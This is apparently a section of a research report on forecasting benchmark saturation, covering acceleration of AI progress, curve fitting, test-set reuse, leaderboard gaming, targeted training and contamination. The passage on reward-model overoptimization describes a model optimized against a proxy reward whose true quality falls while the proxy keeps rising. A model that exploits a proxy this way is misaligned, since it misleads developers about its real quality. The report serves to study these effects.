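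### Evidence that growth is not constant

When Ho and colleagues fitted a capability trend whose growth rate could change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024. Growth was 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95. On its own, this is weak evidence of acceleration, because although the same procedure usually detected a doubling within two or three months in simulations, it also detected one in 38% of the runs where growth never changed.

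Other measures support the finding. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that progress on it sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch links both accelerations to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

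A further acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

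The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, so the choice of method adds about as much uncertainty as the noise in the scores. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

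Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR's estimate that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration is based partly on the redacted evidence. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes it harder to measure the growth rate needed to forecast saturation.

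nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still in use in late 2026, gives a rival explanation. OpenAI's models sped up roughly twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, each company had one speed-up from the same kind of training, and Anthropic's came later. The frontier as a whole would then have doubled its pace only once, and a forecaster should not double it again.

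The unreleased models are some evidence against a single late jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace could fit the public models alone, but not the internal ones. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits well. Even so, faster growth after the jump doesn't show whether AI assistance or a late switch to new training methods caused it.

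Epoch AI's index gives a rough check on the frontier as a whole. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later. This 20-point gain is about 1.3 times Epoch's earlier trend of about 15 points a year. The comparison is uncertain because in November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index, so the two scores may come from different versions.

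The table applies these growth rates to a benchmark with a slope of 4. The last two rows assume that METR's ratios hold on Ho and colleagues' scale and apply to the growth rate after April 2024, a period that covers nearly the same months as METR's baseline.

| Growth assumption | Units a year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| Average over the whole period | 0.55 | 2.0 |
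| After April 2024 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 times the rate after April 2024 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 times the rate after April 2024 | 1.31 | 0.8 |

The growth rate may also keep changing during a benchmark's life. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI must speed up researchers' work by a factor of about four to nine to double overall progress, because progress also depends on compute for training and experiments. As easy improvements run out, AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. But better models may provide that extra help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

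Suppose the growth rate starts at 1.1 units a year and doubles every year. With a slope of 4, the rise from 10% to 90% then takes nine months instead of twelve, and a benchmark that starts at 0.1% lasts about 15 months instead of 25. Acceleration therefore causes the largest errors in the longest-range forecasts. Growth could also slow. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers in September to slow the pace of improvement.

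### Fitting a curve to one benchmark's scores

A forecaster can also skip capability and fit a curve to a benchmark's record scores over time. David Krakauer does this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* with two S-curves, the logistic and the Gompertz. The logistic is the function σ with time in place of capability, and its second half mirrors its first. The Gompertz curve is

score = L · exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀))),

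where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the date of fastest growth. This curve is steepest at 37% of its ceiling and then levels off slowly.

The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve matters a lot when a benchmark's top score is halfway to its ceiling. If the score took 12 months to rise from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, the logistic curve predicts another 12 months to reach 90%, and the Gompertz curve predicts about 19.

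Krakauer compares the curves by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). The two S-curves' scores differ by 0.1 points on GPQA Diamond, 0.2 on MMLU, 0.7 on GSM8K, 1.1 on HumanEval and 1.3 on MATH. Even a difference of 1.3 favours the better curve by less than two to one, which is too little to choose between them, although their predictions differ by more than half.

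With so few scores, even the case for an S-curve is often weak. MMLU, for example, has seven record scores, and each S-curve has four parameters. The usual small-sample correction would add 20 points to an S-curve's AIC but only 3 to a straight line's, which would make the line the best fit even though it eventually passes 100%. These AIC values also measure how well each curve fits scores that Krakauer already had, not how well it forecasts new ones.

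### Predicting scores from training compute

Dates are a poor guide if progress depends mainly on how much compute developers use. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) predict scores from the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage of training. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. Nearly all were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

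Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, depending on their later training. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a boundary, the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute should exceed. They fit it with an S-curve with its own floor and ceiling. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

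Each boundary was fitted on models from one period and checked on models from the next, over three pairs of periods. With an S-curve as the boundary, the share of new models at or below it missed the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A flexible curve missed by 2.4 points, and a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The S-curve did best, but its error is large when only 2% of models should be above the boundary, and the flat line was not much worse.

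The check was also easier than forecasting saturation. The later periods lasted about three months each, and Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered. To forecast when a benchmark will saturate, someone has to extend the curve to larger training runs and guess when developers will carry them out.

The boundary stayed within two points of its target on four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MATH, new models kept exceeding it. A separate fit shows how much later training can raise scores without larger models. The boundary for models with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest dates in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Model size or compute can therefore help predict when a knowledge test will saturate,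 but forecasts based on either would have badly overestimated how long MATH would take to saturate.

### Benchmarks that nobody can solve yet

Forecasts are least reliable when a benchmark is new and every score is near zero. Suppose the best model scores 2% on each of two benchmarks, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 8. At g = 0.55, the first takes 5.5 years to reach 90% and the second takes 1.4 years. A forecaster can't tell the benchmarks apart from a single low score on each, and the difference between two low scores is hard to measure.

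Small tests make this worse. If a model solves none of 50 problems, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55 a year, scores would take 2.3 years to reach 90% from that rate, but 4.1 years from a true rate of 0.1%.

Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. In late 2025, they estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4, which they ranked among the most difficult, saturated in 2026.

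Releasing a few easier tasks alongside the hard ones would provide data for fitting the curve. It would also show whether success falls gradually or abruptly as tasks get harder, although the easy tasks may not resemble the ones that matter.

### Ceilings below 100%

The basic formula lets scores approach 100%, but faulty questions can lower that ceiling. If the ceiling is 92%, a score of 90% is almost 98% of the achievable marks. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55, the lower ceiling adds nearly nine months to the time needed to reach 90%. If the ceiling is 89%, a model can't reach 90% without cheating. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by predicting when scores will reach 90% of the ceiling, but this requires an estimate of the ceiling, which may change if the questions are repaired.

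Perfect scores are hard to fit because σ reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Replacing 100% with 99.9% instead of 99% raises the capability implied by that score by 0.58 units when the slope is 4, which is about a year of progress at the average rate. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect but may not remove it. Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes Epoch's new method as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates, while Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, warns that the method depends on which value replaces 100%.

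### Abilities that improve at different rates

A single capability number works well on average, accounting for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. It underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimates the scores of several Claude models on GeoBench, which tests how well models can tell where a photograph was taken. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and less for images. A coding benchmark may therefore saturate sooner than the general trend suggests, especially if the leading AI company specializes in code.

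Krakauer's analysis suggests that models' abilities may have started to diverge. On four benchmarks, a single factor explained 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% between those released after September 2024. The later group has four models, too few to establish a change. The 92% figure is also weak evidence about whether the skills are separate, since newer models were better than older ones at nearly everything.

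### New methods

A forecaster who completely missed the acceleration in April 2024 would have underestimated capability by 0.34 units a year later. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a model predicted to score 50% would have scored 79%. The error keeps growing for as long as the new method keeps its faster pace.

Ho and colleagues tested a milder case by extrapolating the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models were released. The forecast slightly underestimated capability over the next year, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The earlier scores gave no indication of when such models would appear.

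A new method may also speed up progress on some benchmarks but not others. Epoch AI cautions that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

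## Experiments on repeated testing and targeted training

The growth rate in the capability formula combines general progress with whatever developers do to raise their scores on a particular benchmark. Researchers can separate the two with experiments, but not from a benchmark's past scores. For example, they have recreated old test sets with new images, and have given competing models the same task-specific training before comparing them.

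### The bias from picking the best score

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model on the same 500 questions and reports the best score. If each variant has a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of each score is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.4 points too high on average.

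This bias grows slowly with the number of variants, reaching 5.6 points with 100 and 7.2 with 1,000. The length of the test matters more. With ten such variants, the bias would be about 8 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only 0.8 points on a test with 10,000 questions.

The actual bias is usually smaller because variants of one model make many of the same errors, and luck that they all share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If their errors have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so 3.4 points become 2.4 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9. Variants may also differ in ability, in which case part of the winner's lead is real.

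Repeated testing poses limited danger when the models are chosen in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound: if k models take a test with n questions, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 questions and a million models, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3 percentage points of the model's true accuracy.

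But the bound assumes that nobody uses earlier scores to design later models, and developers routinely do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that such reuse invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the problem with an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. A participant submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these sheets is slightly more accurate than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

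By a rough calculation, combining a thousand random answer sheets on 4,000 questions would produce a sheet that scores about 61%, while the best single sheet would score under 53%. On new questions, the combined sheet would be right half the time, since the participant knows nothing about the subject.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

The attack works because every score reveals a little about the answer key. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit this. An analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout, a set of test items kept aside, only through a program called Thresholdout. If a model does about equally well on both sets, the program reports only that. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it returns a score with random noise added.

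No single test item has much influence on these replies, so the analyst can't work out the answer key from them. The number of models the analyst can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. However, the method needs training data from the same source as the test, which a language model trained on general web text doesn't have.

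The Ladder doesn't need any training data. It stores the best score so far and publishes a new entry's score only if it beats that best by more than a set margin, rounding it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70%, an entry that scores 70.6% is shown as "70%", and its developer learns only that it did not beat the best score by more than a point. However many entries follow, the published score can rise at most 30 more times, which limits what participants can learn.

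Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k entries and n questions, even if participants use every reply to design their next entry. Under the attack on an ordinary leaderboard, the error grows like √(k/n). They also took 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and scored them with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own, so the protection had little downside.

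A participant with several accounts can get around some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Both methods also require an operator who keeps the answers secret and decides which scores to release, so they can't protect a published benchmark that developers run on their own computers.

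### Old models on new test items

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for signs of this bias in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten categories), two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Then they ran old and new models on these sets.

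| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet drop to about five years of progress.

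The newest models generally lost the least accuracy on the new images, even though they came after the most tuning on the old ones. If that tuning had caused the drops, they should have lost the most. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.11 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores.

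This argument depends partly on the choice of scale. A model at 98% has made few errors, so a slightly harder test lowers its score only slightly. In log-odds, the scale used in the capability formula, the best CIFAR-10 model fell more than the older method in the table (1.06 versus 0.78). The experiment makes a large effect of tuning unlikely but can't exclude a small one. The stable ranking is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

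Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison. Organizers split the test items into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. If the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder. Rebecca Roelofs and others studied about a hundred such contests in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) recounts. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that public scores predicted the private ranking remarkably well, even though thousands of teams can enter the same contest.

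### Why years of reuse did so little harm

These tests were large, often with 10,000 items or more, so researchers could gain little from chance. Researchers also didn't behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt suggest that if people use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that a test set wears out more slowly when models make similar mistakes.

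Tuning also can't easily correct a model's answer to a single image, because changing a setting such as the learning rate affects its behaviour on all images at once. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) re-analysed earlier tuning experiments and found no harm from choosing settings by their validation scores in about 60% of runs.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the worst version of this practice, in which developers choose settings by their test scores. They used eight kinds of model on each of five small benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and three GLUE tasks. For each kind of model on each benchmark, they made 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 versions per split, or 36,000 models in all. They then compared the version that had the best test score to the one they would have chosen using separate validation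 data.

Choosing a model version by its test-set score inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as the random split of the data. In many cases both methods picked the same version. Rankings barely changed when every kind of model had the same advantage. The practice does more harm when only one competitor uses it. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which one model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

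Older benchmarks are more saturated, which Akhtar and colleagues attributed to cumulative exposure. The replications suggest that reusing the test set contributes little to this pattern by itself, but that finding applies mainly to large tests. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, and reusing a test set that small could add several points to a score.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

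Chatbot Arena uses prompts written by its visitors instead of a fixed set of questions. Visitors compare the replies of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A lead of 17 points corresponds to winning about 52% of the votes.

Some developers could test many variants in private and publish only the best. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. With that margin of error, publishing the better of two identical entries would gain about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27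 would gain about 21.

The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in skill, and finding the better version is a legitimate reason to test. In their simulations, the best of 20 variants gained about 50 points, but part of that gain may also be real, because the simulated variants differed in skill as well as luck.

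The site's operators disputed the analysis, saying that every developer was free to submit more models and that publishing ratings for models the public couldn't use was pointless. Their reply is more about fairness than statistics. Even if every developer may submit as many variants as it likes, published ratings will be too high, and the developers who submit the most will gain the most. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a competitor on the site, found no private entries from academic laboratories. They recommend publishing every rating permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

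A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the site. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival could move an unchanged model up by as many as 15 places, from 19th to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical.

Private testing also gives developers the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the prompts on the site. To measure the effect of training on such data, the researchers trained versions of a model on equal amounts of material but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising this share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

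### Practising for the task

Training of this kind is well understood and can raise a score far more than picking a variant that scored well by luck. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

Developers can target a benchmark as early as pretraining by selecting the text a model trains on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A small classifier learns to recognize the top-ranked documents, then filters the whole collection, by default keeping the best-matching 10% of the text. This can prepare a model for a test without training it on the test's questions.

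Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much preparing for a benchmark raises scores by training old and new models on the same practice questions, which eliminated the newer models' lead. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

They then tried to recreate the lead by giving copies of the older models this practice and comparing them with the originals. The trained copies pulled ahead by about as much as the newer models had, and the lead disappeared again once both groups had practised.

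A further experiment suggests that familiarity with the format mattered more than memorized questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, two older question sets, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the text. Newer models had a large lead when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. The questions were the same in both formats, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the lead. On MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers scored the answers as continuations.

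Giving models equal practice changed their rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. It also reduced the apparent improvement since November 2023 in scores at a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its original size. This estimate comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters released by mid-2024, so it doesn't show how much of a current frontier model's score comes from practice.

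A one-time gain as large as the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K would bring saturation forward by only about six to seven months. The log-odds of the best GSM8K score rose by roughly 1.4 a year, and at that pace going from 40% to 59% takes that long. The gain doesn't repeat, because a model that has already practised learns little from the same practice. Targeted training would keep bringing saturation forward only if developers kept finding better ways to do it.

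Fine-tuning models on practice examples can also help forecasters. Without it, the older models scored close to chance on MMLU until they were trained with about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a seventeenth as much. A linear fit to the logarithm of training compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. If all models score near the floor on a new benchmark, a forecaster could therefore fine-tune small models on similar tasks to see whether the ability is already emerging.

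### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they trained every model on the benchmark's own training set. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With this training, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%.

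After this training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the models' apparent specialization may reflect what they practised, at least among models with up to 14 billion parameters. This makes the forecasting formula's use of a single capability number seem more reasonable, but it also suggests that a forecaster who uses ordinary scores in the formula will mistake some of the effects of practice for capability.

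Many benchmarks have no suitable training set, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, train models on the test questions without their answers. The model is first trained on one question with a known answer. It then answers each remaining question many times and is rewarded whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. To check that the models weren't merely adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a test and found almost the same accuracy on the other half.

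They applied this method to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve reasoning. In published results, those versions led the original by 27 points on average. After the extra practice, the lead nearly vanished. However, one version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its advantage.

Wang and Heckel interpret most of the 27 points as familiarity with the task. A more cautious reading is that the original model could acquire the same skill with little training. The published gap is still real for someone who uses a model without retraining it, because that person benefits from the version that already has the skill.

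Equal practice might also change what developers aim for. *Leaderboard Incentives*, presented at a 2026 conference, treats benchmarking as a game between developers who choose how much to train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games without a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. If testers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and the ranking in it follows the models' underlying quality. Testers would need permission to retrain the models, which they rarely have for the leading commercial ones.

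### When more optimization lowers true quality

In the experiments described so far, optimization made scores rise faster than the ability behind them. It can also make that ability fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, measured this in chatbot training, where a reward model (a network that predicts which reply people would prefer) replaces human judges. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used one "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its judgments, optimized a chatbot against these proxies, and tracked the chatbot's score from the gold model.

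They measured the amount of optimization by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the chatbot's outputs before and after. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α sets the initial benefit and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Both depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data it learned from. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting value at d = e^(α/β).

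With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, falls to 1.3 at a distance of 8 and returns to zero at about 12. The proxy score can keep rising after the gold score has started to fall, so a developer who sees only the proxy score would not see the decline.

Gao and colleagues also studied a simpler method that generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score follows d(α − βd), where the distance d is given by d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 10 replies gives a distance of only 1.2, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 2.4. Selection therefore optimizes more weakly than training, which is consistent with the small biases in the image benchmarks.

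Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Without one, a developer can't calculate in advance where the peak will be.

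A benchmark score is also a proxy, but the curve applies to it only loosely. A reward model can give high scores to bad replies, and training will push a model toward those replies. On a test with a sound answer key, a model has to give the right answer to score, unless it cheats. The ImageNet replication found no fall in true quality after almost a decade of optimization. Nobody can place a benchmark on the curve, because there is no gold score for general ability and outsiders can't measure how far a developer has optimized. Even a known peak wouldn't give a saturation date, because saturation depends on the proxy score, which can keep rising after the peak.

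Benchmarks that rely on human votes or another model's judgment are closer to the original experiment. The Arena data that doubled the win rate on ArenaHard barely improved results on other tasks, which looks like the flattening part of the curve. Singh and colleagues did not report a general decline on those tasks, but their training budget was fixed and fairly small. A developer with far more Arena data could train much further.

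## Leaked answers, faulty items and cheating

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions may have learned only their answers, whereas practice on similar tasks can teach it some things that help with new questions. This leakage, called contamination, can make a benchmark look saturated before models have the ability it tests. Faulty questions can stop scores from rising while models still have a lot of room to improve.

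### How test items reach training data

Test items can get into training data accidentally. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A developer who filters out the original can easily miss the copies. Items can also get in through distillation, where one model trains on the outputs of another model that has memorized the items.

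The answers to many coding benchmarks were public before the benchmarks existed. SWE-bench tasks come from issues that open-source projects had already fixed, and AI developers train models on those projects' code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the fixes were still present in the projects' code.

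### Searching for copies

Developers can search their training data for long passages that match test items, but this misses paraphrases. Outsiders don't have the training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in a model's output.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for leaked items from 20 benchmarks in four public base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model then wrote out its full question and answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

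When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced items, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh because it assumes the model couldn't have solved any of the leaked items. On GSM8K, ERNIE did not reproduce 19.9% of the items, and it got about 86% of those right, compared with 91% overall. Either it can solve most such problems anyway, or it had also memorized items that it did not write out. The detected leaks therefore added at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average, and possibly much less.

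### Twin tests

Another way to measure the effect of leaks is to write new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K and called the new set GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from AI, and 1,205 remained after the researchers checked the answers and matched their size to that of GSM8K's answers.

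The ImageNet replication left doubts about whether its new images were harder than the originals, so it matters whether the new math problems were harder than GSM8K's. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set was no harder.

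The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Frontier models scored about the same on both. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points. The largest drops were too large to be chance, but the comparison could have missed a leak that raised scores by only a point or two.

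Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so memorization may account for about a third of the differences in drop size between models. Practice on similar problems could explain some of the rest.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that the company filtered the training data only for its largest model. They think a strong enough model can solve these problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, leaked answers distort scores less as models get better at a task.

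A more recent comparison uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so familiarity with the originals may not fully explain the lower scores.

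### Items from before and after a training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to look for leaks by comparing each model's scores on earlier and later problems. The 511 problems came from three programming-contest sites and were dated between May 2023 and May 2024.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so monthly scores are noisy, but chance can't explain a fall that large. Its scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the model had trained on LeetCode solutions. Codestral's drop was smaller, from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and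 the Claude 3 family, showed no sharp change.

A drop as small as Codestral's might only mean that later problems were harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore adds control models whose training data ended after the last problem, so that any change in their scores reflects difficulty alone. If a control model's score also fell by five points, leaks would account for only about three points of Codestral's eight-point drop. With this adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 did 5.1 points better on problems from before its cutoff, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The clearest differences came at dates two or three months before its actual cutoff, so the researchers did not claim to have found contamination.

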